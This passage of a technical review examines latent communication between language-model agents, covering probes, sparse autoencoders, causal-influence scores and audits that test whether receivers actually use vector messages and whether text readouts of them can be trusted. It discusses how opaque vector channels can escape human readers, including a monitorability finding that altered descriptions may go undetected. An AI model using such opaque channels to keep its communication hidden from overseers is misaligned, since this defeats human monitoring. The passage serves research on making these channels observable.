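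High accuracy means that a simple calculation can extract the day from the vectors. Showing that the sender's text lacks the day takes a separate test on the text. The day also may not help the receiver. Yang and colleagues warn that a separately trained probe may find information that the receiver's own computation can't reach. If accuracy is low, the vectors may still contain the day, because a weighted sum can miss information that a more complicated calculation would find.

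### Word probabilities, confidence and parallel reasoning

Ordinary text leaves out the word probabilities. The logit lens gives them exactly for last-layer states, so they need no probe. This loss is the most certain of all the candidates, but it is less clear whether it matters. CIPHER's ablation suggests that the probabilities help where the sender is uncertain, but the result has a second explanation.

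Confidence depends partly on how spread out these probabilities are, but models also seem to represent it separately. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined hidden states in Google's Gemma models and found directions linked to regulating entropy. This evidence comes from single models, not from messages between agents. A sender can also put its confidence into words, but it may leave it out or state it inaccurately.

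The evidence that the vectors contain several lines of reasoning at once is the weakest. A state that favours both "Thursday" and "Friday" contains two candidates for the next word, but two lines of reasoning would also include what follows from each, for example that Thursday requires a different room and Friday an earlier start. Interlat's narrow lead on the hardest mathematics problems is weak evidence that the vectors contain this, and the tests of averaged embeddings are mostly evidence against it. Even if they do, a text sender can write out two plans one after the other, though this takes more tokens.

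### Context and the sender's role

A KV cache that includes the sender's prompt gives the receiver context that a written message normally omits. To measure the effect of this context, Yang and colleagues gave the last agent in a chain the earlier agents' prompts, without any latent steps or written messages. Qwen3-4B averaged 79.2% over seven tests with the earlier prompts, compared with 76.5% when the last agent had only its own. Qwen3-8B averaged 81.6% with them and 79.1% without. The usual text message may well leave out something useful, but the missing prompts are themselves text, so the sender could forward them.

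*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at ICML 2026, examined the hidden states of a four-agent system working on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and code. A linear classifier could identify both the type of task and each agent's role almost perfectly from these states.

These results require very little information. Choosing among three types of task takes at most 1.6 bits and choosing among four roles takes at most 2, so both together would use about a fifth of the maximum information one token can carry. The results are also unsurprising if each agent has its own instructions. A critic's written comments usually look like criticism, so text may well reveal the role too. To show that text loses this information, an experimenter would have to run the same classification on the agents' written messages.

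The hidden states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. A receiver could use this signal, because a fluent wrong answer can look like a right one. But the study found the signal equally in agents that worked alone, so it comes from the base model and not from the collaboration. A cache has entries from every layer, including the middle ones, while a message made of last-layer states would presumably contain a weaker signal.

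According to the study, most of the representation space is effectively unused, which is further evidence that a vector contains less than its storage size suggests. But if "unused" means that the states hardly vary in most directions, some of those directions could still matter. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, a small part of a concept's vector largely determined what the model reported.

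*LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system where a mathematics, a science and a code agent each take latent steps on the same question, and describes the agents as highly redundant. The cosine similarity between two agents' vectors ranged from 0.55 to 0.77. The effective rank (roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses) of all three agents' vectors together was about 43% lower than the sum of their separate values. The reduction would be about 0% for three agents with nothing in common and 67% for three identical ones.

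Zhang and colleagues then trained a compressor to replace the agents' 120 vectors with 64. Qwen3-4B averaged 76.3% with the compressed message, 75.9% with full LatentMAS caches and 75.6% with text. The compressor is a language model without its output layer, and it reads the question, so it may account for some of the accuracy. Even so, three vector messages evidently contain much less than three times the content of one. Agents that write text about the same question would also repeat each other.

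### How a sparse autoencoder lists features

A probe finds only what the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes every vector as a combination of a few of them. In one common version, the calculation is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h,\; k), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z$$

The encoder gives every feature a score for the vector h. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the scores that remain. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "someone is absent". The resulting list of named features leaves out any part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild.

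*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this method to messages between agents that process images and text. Each message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each, and the dictionary has 4,096 features. To send a sparse version, the system transmits the index and the score of each active feature:

$$\text{size} = N \cdot k \cdot (b_{\mathrm{idx}} + b_{\mathrm{val}})$$

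N is the number of positions, and the two b's are the bytes per index and per score. For example, with 32 active features and two bytes for each b, a position would take 128 bytes instead of 2,048, a 16-fold reduction. A factor of two comes from storing each number in two bytes instead of four, and the paper warns against crediting the whole reduction to sparse coding.

### Wenzel's comparison of three channels

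In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) used SAE features to test whether language models have knowledge of the world that text cannot express. Wenzel measured how well a probe could distinguish concepts using a dense channel of complete vectors, a sparse channel of SAE features and a text channel. The probe's accuracy was 99.4% with the sparse channel, which is 28 times smaller than the dense one, and 80.4% with text.

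The 28-fold compression is relative to the dense vectors, not to text. If the dense message were a single state of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the sparse message would take up 293 bytes, about the same as 50 words of English.

The 19-point gap shows that the probe extracted more from the vectors than from the text, but the gap has several possible explanations. Text must be converted into numbers before a classifier can use it, so the score depends on that conversion as well as on the words. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), replacing trained features with random directions still gave scores of about 74% on two probing benchmarks, with the same number of features active. Scrambling the decoder hardly changed the scores, so a high score does not show that the features can rebuild the vector. These benchmarks differ from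 Wenzel's task, but they show that an uninformative method can score far above zero.

Wenzel also followed the features through a round trip, in which the model's state becomes text and the text becomes a state again. The trip destroyed 88% of the features and put different ones in their place. Wenzel calls this replacement, as opposed to attenuation, which would leave the same features at lower strength. In the following invented example, the sender's state concerns Ana's absence on Tuesday, and the text reads "She's off the day after Monday":

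| Feature | Original strength | After attenuation | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is absent | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| The word "Tuesday" | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Start of a sentence | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal wording | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The phrase "day after" | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| End of a sentence | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Informal wording | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Replacement removes three of the four original features here, but a reader can still learn from the text when Ana is away, so a loss of 88% can sound worse than it is. A model's state before it writes a sentence would probably differ in many features from its state after reading one, even if the sentence left nothing out. A useful control would be to paraphrase a text and count how many features change. If paraphrasing alone replaced 80% of them, little of the 88% would necessarily be lost meaning.

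Wenzel likewise concludes that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form, not meaning that matters for the task. *Dense SAE Latents* documents surface-form features, including some that track position in a text and others that respond to particular letters.

The conclusion rests on Wenzel's practical test of the channels, which used tasks involving concepts in different languages. The vector channel matched the text channel but never exceeded it, and adding vector features to the text did not help. Vectors ought to do well on such tasks. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B often represent grammatical number, gender and tense in the same way across languages, so a message made of such features would need no translation.

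The 19-point lead in the probe test did not produce a lead in the tasks. This is good evidence against treating probe accuracy as a measure of useful content, but it does not prove that the lost features encode only surface form. The receiver may have been unable to use those features, or the tasks may have been so simple that the text conveyed everything they required. Wenzel therefore calls for tasks with more complex concepts.

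The study also tested vectors from different models. After a Procrustes alignment, the kind of rotation that StateBridge uses, the best match for a state from the other model was correct in 92% of cases for Llama and Mistral. Wenzel attributes a loss of 3 to 10 percentage points to the linear alignment, and nonlinear methods reduced this loss.

Vectors can do worse than text on programming tasks. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that agents exchanging vectors wrote code better than a single agent, but that agents exchanging text did substantially better still. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B solved 65.9% of the HumanEval+ problems with LatentMAS and 90.2% with text. The latent system produced many more programs that were invalid or could not be parsed, which suggests that the vectors disrupted the final agent's writing and did not merely leave out information.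 Zhang and colleagues found no such gap, with 76.2% for LatentMAS and 75.9% for text, but they used base models and a different arrangement of agents.

### Would more words have closed the gap?

Wenzel's scores do not show whether longer text messages would have matched the vectors, but the capacity of text is an unlikely cause of the gap. Peng and colleagues use the bits-per-token limit to calculate that a 64-token message can carry at most 1,101 bits, and they present this limit as a bottleneck. But identifying one of 1,000 concepts takes only 10 bits, less than the maximum for one token, so even a short text could have named the concept. Where the probe was wrong, either the text did not identify the concept clearly or the probe failed to recognise it.

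*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how message length affects agents that exchange only text. The agents explored invented worlds in a series of "lives" and left notes for the next life. Fresh agents that received the complete written record did about as well as agents that had lived through the events. When the writer had to fit its knowledge into 300 characters, the next life scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower than one with the full record. In longer chains, most of the loss came from repeated compression as each agent rewrote the note it had received.

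Longer messages closed the gap in this case, but 300 characters could have been enough. The designer of each world fit all its facts into a note of that length. The agents had difficulty working out what to include, and that choice matters less in a longer message.

When both agents run the same model, a text of reasonable length can specify everything in the vectors, because the receiver can rebuild them from the sender's prompt and any tokens the sender wrote. An observer can rerun a LatentMAS planner in the same way. For example, a 200-token prompt and a 200-token message make a 400-token text that identifies everything in a 59 MB cache from Qwen3-8B, although the receiver has to repeat the sender's computation to rebuild the cache.

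However, those 400 tokens do not state the sender's unwritten conclusions. To test whether the sender can describe those conclusions in a short message, researchers could ask it for messages of 20, 100 and 500 tokens and compare the receiver's performance with each message to its performance with the vectors. If the text scores levelled off below the vector score, the vectors would contain something useful that the sender can't put into words. If the text scores reached the vector score as the messages got longer, the shorter messages had left too much out.

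## Whether the receiver uses what a readout shows

Suppose a readout of the scheduling agent's vectors gives "Ana is away on Tuesday, so Thursday is best", and the second agent then invites everyone for Thursday. Even if the readout is correct, it may not explain the invitation. If the second agent can see Ana's calendar, it would have chosen Thursday without any message, and an observer who credits the vectors is wrong about the cause.

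### Signalling and listening

Researchers studying agents that invent their own codes encountered this problem early. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties of a message. *Positive signalling* means that the message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, and *positive listening* means that it changes what the receiver does.

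Signalling can develop even when the receiver ignores it. Lowe and colleagues found this in simple games where two agents each choose an action and a table sets their rewards. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of how the networks were built.

Lenses, learned decoders and probes examine only the message, so on their own they can show that it carries information from the sender (signalling) but not that the receiver uses it (listening). Liang and Pan found an example in a single model, where vectors were readable but had no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives some reasons for this: a model may take a shortcut through its prompt or cache, or reach an answer before the latent steps begin.

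To measure listening, an experimenter has to change the message and keep everything else the same. Lowe and colleagues propose a score for this, the causal influence of communication. For a receiver that observes o, it is the mutual information between the message m and the receiver's action a when the experimenter sets the message:

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\, p(a \mid o, m)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o, m)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

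Suppose the message is equally likely to favour Thursday or Friday, and the second agent follows it 90% of the time. The influence is then 0.53 bits. If the agent ignores the message and goes by the calendar, the influence is 0, even if a readout clearly shows the word "Thursday".

Lowe and colleagues accept one indirect sign of listening, which is an increase in the agents' reward when a channel is added. They argue that the agents must then be using the channel to transmit some kind of information. Two audits from the summer of 2026 show why this inference is unreliable for language models.

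### Splitting a gain into two parts

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, by Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu, appeared in July 2026 and examines LatentMAS. The audit replaces the cache just before the receiver loads it and leaves the receiver's prompt and settings unchanged. The receiver gets one of four things:

- no message;
- an other-example message, of about the same length as the real one;
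- a self-generated message, which the receiver produces itself with the same amount of computation;
- the real message.

These settings define five quantities:

| Quantity | How Zhang and Emu measure it |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | How much the real message reveals about whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | Difference between the receiver's predictions with the real message and with none |
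| Causal influence of communication | Difference between its predictions with the real message and with an other-example message |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with an other-example message |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with a self-generated message |

With U for accuracy, the total effect of the real message is a sum of two parts:

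$$U_{\mathrm{real}} - U_{\mathrm{none}} = (U_{\mathrm{other}} - U_{\mathrm{none}}) + (U_{\mathrm{real}} - U_{\mathrm{other}})$$

The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message concerns the wrong problem. The second is the content-attributable gain. Zhang and Emu used 40 latent steps and averaged over four other-example messages per problem. Their results, in percentage points, cover GSM8K, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

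| Test and model | Problems × runs | Total effect | Other-example effect | Content gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

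On MATH-500, the real messages helped Qwen3-4B solve nine more of the 60 problems. Messages about other problems helped it solve five more on average. The remaining four, or 44% of the gain, depended on the message being about the right problem. The 95% interval for this part of the gain runs from 0.42 to 12.50 percentage points, so it could be close to zero or most of the total.

On GSM8K, receiving a LatentMAS cache of any kind lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. The intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two nearly cancel, the total effect is only three fewer correct answers out of 300, which could be mistaken for a message that does nothing.

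With the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the content gain on MATH-500 shrinks to 1.88 points, with an interval that includes zero, and on GSM8K both parts change sign. With 40 to 60 problems per test, these estimates are too rough to show that model size explains the difference. The intervals for GSM8K and MATH-500 are also all too wide to establish that a content gain is negligible, which Zhang and Emu define as less than one point in either direction.

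Two things could explain why a message about the wrong problem helps, though the audit tests neither. First, a LatentMAS cache also contains the sender's instructions, which are the same for every problem, and Yang and colleagues found that earlier agents' prompts help by themselves. Second, the receiver's output is limited to 2,048 tokens. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS shortens the final answers, so a message of any content could help the receiver finish a long solution before the limit.

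On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10.00 points higher with the real message than with a message it generated itself, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. The real message had the same lead over no message, so the self-generated messages gave no average gain, even though they were about the right problem. Messages from the separate sender about the wrong problem raised the score by 8.13 points. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content gain is small. If so, most of that value seems to come from something all the sender's messages share, which a readout of one particular message would be unlikely to reveal.

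Measuring changes in the receiver's predictions cannot replace these accuracy comparisons. Zhang and Emu measured how much the probabilities of the receiver's first token changed, and found that large changes on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge did not come with higher accuracy. On MATH-500, messages raised accuracy even in runs where these probabilities hardly changed.

### When the receiver needs the message

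The receiver in that audit can read each question and solve it alone, so a small content gain might mean either that the cache fails to deliver its content or that the receiver doesn't need it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) separate these explanations in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by adding a task that the receiver can't solve alone.

In this task, only the sender sees four facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver gets one of the signal words and has to choose which of four names it belongs to. The names and signal words are random strings created for the test, so the receiver can't have learned the facts in training, and a guess is right 25% of the time.

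With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen four facts that did not include the answer, accuracy was between 23.4% and 25.2%. With a message from another example, accuracy fell to about 11% because the receiver relied on the wrong cache, and around 64% of its answers matched the other example's facts. The result was similar with two other Qwen3 models and Microsoft's phi-4, and somewhat weaker with Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 84% to 86%. It also held when the facts were written as short paragraphs of prose.

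This is close to the clearest possible evidence that a receiver uses the sender's message. However, the facts were in the sender's prompt, so the test shows only that a receiver can read the text positions of a cache, not that the latent steps add anything.

Cheng and colleagues then made the same swap on ordinary benchmarks, with 500 questions and five runs per test:

| Test and model | Real message | Other-example message | Difference (90% interval) |
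|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 90.76% | 89.24% | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 93.56% | 94.00% | −0.44 (−1.06 to 0.18) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 88.28% | 88.08% | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-14B | 96.40% | 96.44% | −0.04 (−0.66 to 0.58) |
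| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

Before looking at the results, they set a margin of 2.8 points, the average gain over text agents that Zou and colleagues report for the sequential design. All seven differences are smaller than this margin by their statistical test. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage for the real message but could not establish that the difference was within the margin.

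The receivers did react to the intervention. Replacing the cache with random numbers of the same mean and spread reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy to almost zero. On MedQA, replacing the real cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, whereas using a cache about a different patient lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but almost any would do. Testing only the zeros would have wrongly suggested that it relies heavily on the sender's medical reasoning.

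The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 95.8% on ARC-Challenge with the zeroed cache, 7.5 points more than with the real message.

A difference of zero is an average, so the content may still have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who reads the messages. An observer could correctly recover the question from a GSM8K cache, and perhaps some intermediate results from its latent steps, even though Qwen3-8B would score the same with the cache of an unrelated problem.

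### Facts that arrive and go unused

The task with invented facts also shows how much depends on the system. Cheng and colleagues gave it to two others. KVComm passes on the cache of only some layers, here 11 of 36. For Cache-to-Cache they used the published fuser, with Qwen2.5-7B as the sender. The receiver was Qwen3-8B throughout, and the percentages are averages over three runs of 500 questions:

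| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real message | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Other-example message | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Message without the needed fact | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache filled with zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

With KVComm, the receiver used some of the content, but it scored only 9 points higher with the real message than with one from another example, compared with 89 points higher for LatentMAS. With Cache-to-Cache, the difference was 0.3 points and changed sign between runs. When the researchers put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, the receiver answered nearly every question correctly in all three systems.

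The two weaker systems matter most for readouts. KVComm always includes the first layer, so the first-layer lookup should recover all four facts word for word from the cache that the receiver loads. An observer could answer the question from this readout, though the receiver usually can't. The same lookup would work on the sender's original cache in Cache-to-Cache, where the receiver did no better than guessing.

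Cheng and colleagues limit this finding to the published version of Cache-to-Cache and don't claim that its benchmark gains are false. In the design that Fu and colleagues describe, both models have the question, so training does little to teach the fuser to carry private facts. The KVComm result depends on a selection of layers that the researchers calibrated on similar questions, so results on other tasks may be worse.

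### How far the two audits agree

Both audits find that a rise in accuracy does not reveal what a message contributes, and both find large effects that survive when the message is about the wrong problem. They also agree on the direction of the effects for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. If the zeroed cache takes the place of no message, Cheng and colleagues' averages split in the same way as Zhang and Emu's:

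$$-1.24 = -2.76 + 1.52 \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad -1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

The two baselines aren't identical, because a receiver still attends to positions filled with zeros. In both audits, though, having a cache does some harm, and the cache's content offsets part of that harm.

The audits disagree about the size of the content gain. Cheng and colleagues estimate it at 1.52 points, and the other audit's 5.17 lies well outside their margin. The smaller estimate deserves more weight because it rests on 2,500 answers per setting, compared with 300 in the other audit. Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K questions from the training split, which the models may have memorised, but a repetition on the test split with Qwen3-8B also found no advantage for the real message.

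Neither audit is conclusive about harder problems. Only Zhang and Emu tested MATH-500, where the content gain was largest, and they did only a single run.

### Mismatched messages and noise in Interlat

LatentMAS receivers have no training in reading caches from other agents. Interlat's actor does, and one term in its training loss pushes its predictions with the right message away from those with a message from another task. Du and colleagues tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B actor on ALFWorld with several replacements:

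| What the actor receives | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 70.48% | 65.42% |
| Message from another task | 61.43% | 61.94% |
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | 65.71% | 64.93% |
| Noise with the same covariance and a mean of zero | 60.00% | 61.94% |
| Randomly rotated message, same mean and covariance | 57.86% | 63.68% |
| No message | 62.14% | 62.19% |

Giving the actor a message from another task removed the whole gain on both kinds of task. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the actor relies on task-specific reasoning in the vectors. But training rewarded the actor for treating mismatched messages differently, so some drop was to be expected. The evidence would be stronger if the actor had started to carry out the other task's plan, as the LatentMAS receivers adopted the wrong facts. Du and colleagues don't report whether it did.

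Du and colleagues also write that performance falls further when noise replaces the message than when another task's message does. For this actor, that is true of zero-mean noise on familiar tasks. But noise with the original mean did better than another task's message, keeping 43% of the gain on familiar tasks and 85% on new ones. The 85% is a rough figure because the full gain on new tasks is only 3.2 points. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B actor fits their description better. It completed 44.5% of familiar tasks with this noise and 53.6% with another task's message.

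The matched noise still carries some content. Its mean appears to come from the message it replaces, and the average direction of a plan's vectors may well indicate whether the task involves heating an egg or finding a lamp, but the order and the individual words are lost. A logit lens would show a readable plan for the real message and presumably nonsense for the noise, yet the larger actor did almost equally well with either on new tasks. It may be using only the gist of the plan, in which case a word-by-word readout shows far more than the actor uses.

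### Changing one fact

A more precise intervention is to change a single fact on the sender's side and predict how the receiver's answer should change. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* does this with its trained four-vector messages. On a synthetic lookup task, changing the sender's fact changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% the receiver chose the answer that the new fact implied. With the larger model Dream-7B, on another synthetic task, the receiver chose the implied answer every time.

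These experiments show that the receiver uses the messages, without translating the vectors into text. One of them tests two agents on real science questions, with each agent holding one of the two facts needed. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 46.8% with messages from other questions and 80.8% with the real ones. Messages from other questions therefore lowered accuracy by 25.8 points, and replacing them with the real ones raised it by 34.0, for a total gain of 8.2 points. Training encourages these messages to preserve the correct answer option, so a message from another question probably points to a wrong option, which would explain the large drop.

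The same intervention, combined with a readout, tests the observer's explanation. In the scheduling example, the experimenter changes Ana's day off in the sender's prompt from Tuesday to Thursday. If the readout changes and the invitation moves to Friday, the fact plausibly explains the choice. If only the readout changes, the message indicates the fact but the receiver does not use it. If only the invitation changes, the readout misses something that the receiver uses.

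*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) applies this idea inside a single model. It pairs math problems that differ in one intermediate value, then checks whether the decoded reasoning contains the changed value and whether the answer is consistent with it. The paper's own model, which has a built-in decoder for its latent steps, passed this test far more often than models whose vectors had to be read through the unembedding.

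### What a text version can be expected to reproduce

A text version can state a message's problem-specific content. If the rest of a gain comes only from the presence of a well-formed cache, no statement about the problem can describe that part. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, even a perfect statement of the problem-specific content might therefore account for only 6.67 of the 15.00 points gained, in which case an evaluator who expected it to account for all 15 would reject a good readout.

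The opposite error is possible on GSM8K, where the same model loses 6.17 points when it receives a cache of any kind. A text version that kept the content and avoided this harm would do better than the vectors, and an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the readout had captured everything.

These figures are a guide rather than a strict limit, because the split is arithmetic. The two parts may not come from separate mechanisms, and text has general effects, such as making the prompt longer. The part that remains with an other-example message can also include text, such as the sender's instructions. An observer can read those, but they are the same every time and don't explain why the receiver gave this particular answer.

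### Sending the readout in place of the vectors

The direct test of a readout is to give it to the receiver instead of the vectors. The audits suggest which runs it would need. Besides no message, the real vectors and an other-example message, the receiver should get:

- the readout of the real vectors;
- a readout that the same decoder writes from an other-example message, while it sees the right question;
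- a text that a decoder writes from the question alone, with no vectors.

The last two runs adapt the shuffled-vector and task-text controls for decoders. They show whether the decoder helps the receiver by solving the problem itself.

The evaluator can compare the content gain of the text with that of the vectors:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\mathrm{readout}} - U_{\mathrm{readout,\,other}}}{U_{\mathrm{real}} - U_{\mathrm{other}}}$$

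As an invented example, suppose accuracy is 60% without a message, 75% with the real vectors and 68% with a message from another example. It is 66% with the readout and 61% with a readout of the wrong vectors. The content gain is 75 − 68 = 7 points for the vectors and 66 − 61 = 5 points for the readout, so ρ is 5/7, or 71%. Measuring both gains from the no-message accuracy would give 6/15, which would suggest that the readout kept 40% of the message, but 8 of those 15 points remain when the message concerns the wrong problem.

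The ratio is useless when the vectors have no content gain, as in most of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark results. The test therefore needs tasks where the sender has information that the receiver lacks. It also needs many problems. With 60 problems, Zhang and Emu's interval on MATH-500 extends about 6 points either way. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 1.5 points either way would take nearly 1,000 problems.

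Equal accuracy doesn't establish that the readout has the same effect as the vectors, because the receiver could make different mistakes with each. The evaluator should also feed the receiver the same answer text after the vectors and after the readout, and compare the probabilities it gives each next token. Running the receiver twice with different random draws shows how often its final answers differ by chance. If the readout changes the answers no more often than that, and leads to the same wrong ones, it is a good replacement for the vectors with that receiver on those tasks.

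A fair substitution test needs a receiver that can use both vectors and text. Interlat's actor did worse with the written plan than with the vectors it was trained on. That comparison is close to a substitution test, but the text was the sender's own plan rather than a readout. An untrained LatentMAS receiver would be fairer because it reads text as well as any ordinary model.

With a natural language autoencoder, the evaluator could avoid the difference in format by turning the description back into a vector and sending that. The receiver might then behave normally even if the description were partly false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the usual score for these systems compares vectors, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing one token of a description turned the reconstructed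 vector by 1.6 degrees, when the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the original. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Friday" might therefore go unnoticed in the vector, although it would mislead anyone who read the description. Sending the text itself avoids this problem because the receiver has to rely on the same words as the observer.

Andreas and colleagues ran an early form of the test in 2017. They let players with different codes communicate through their translator, and belief matching again led to higher reward than choosing phrases by frequency of use. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for language-model agents, in which a decoded readout replaces the vectors. Pham and colleagues converted CIPHER's messages to text only after the debate had ended, and Zou and colleagues wrote debug texts alongside the caches but never gave those texts to the next agent.
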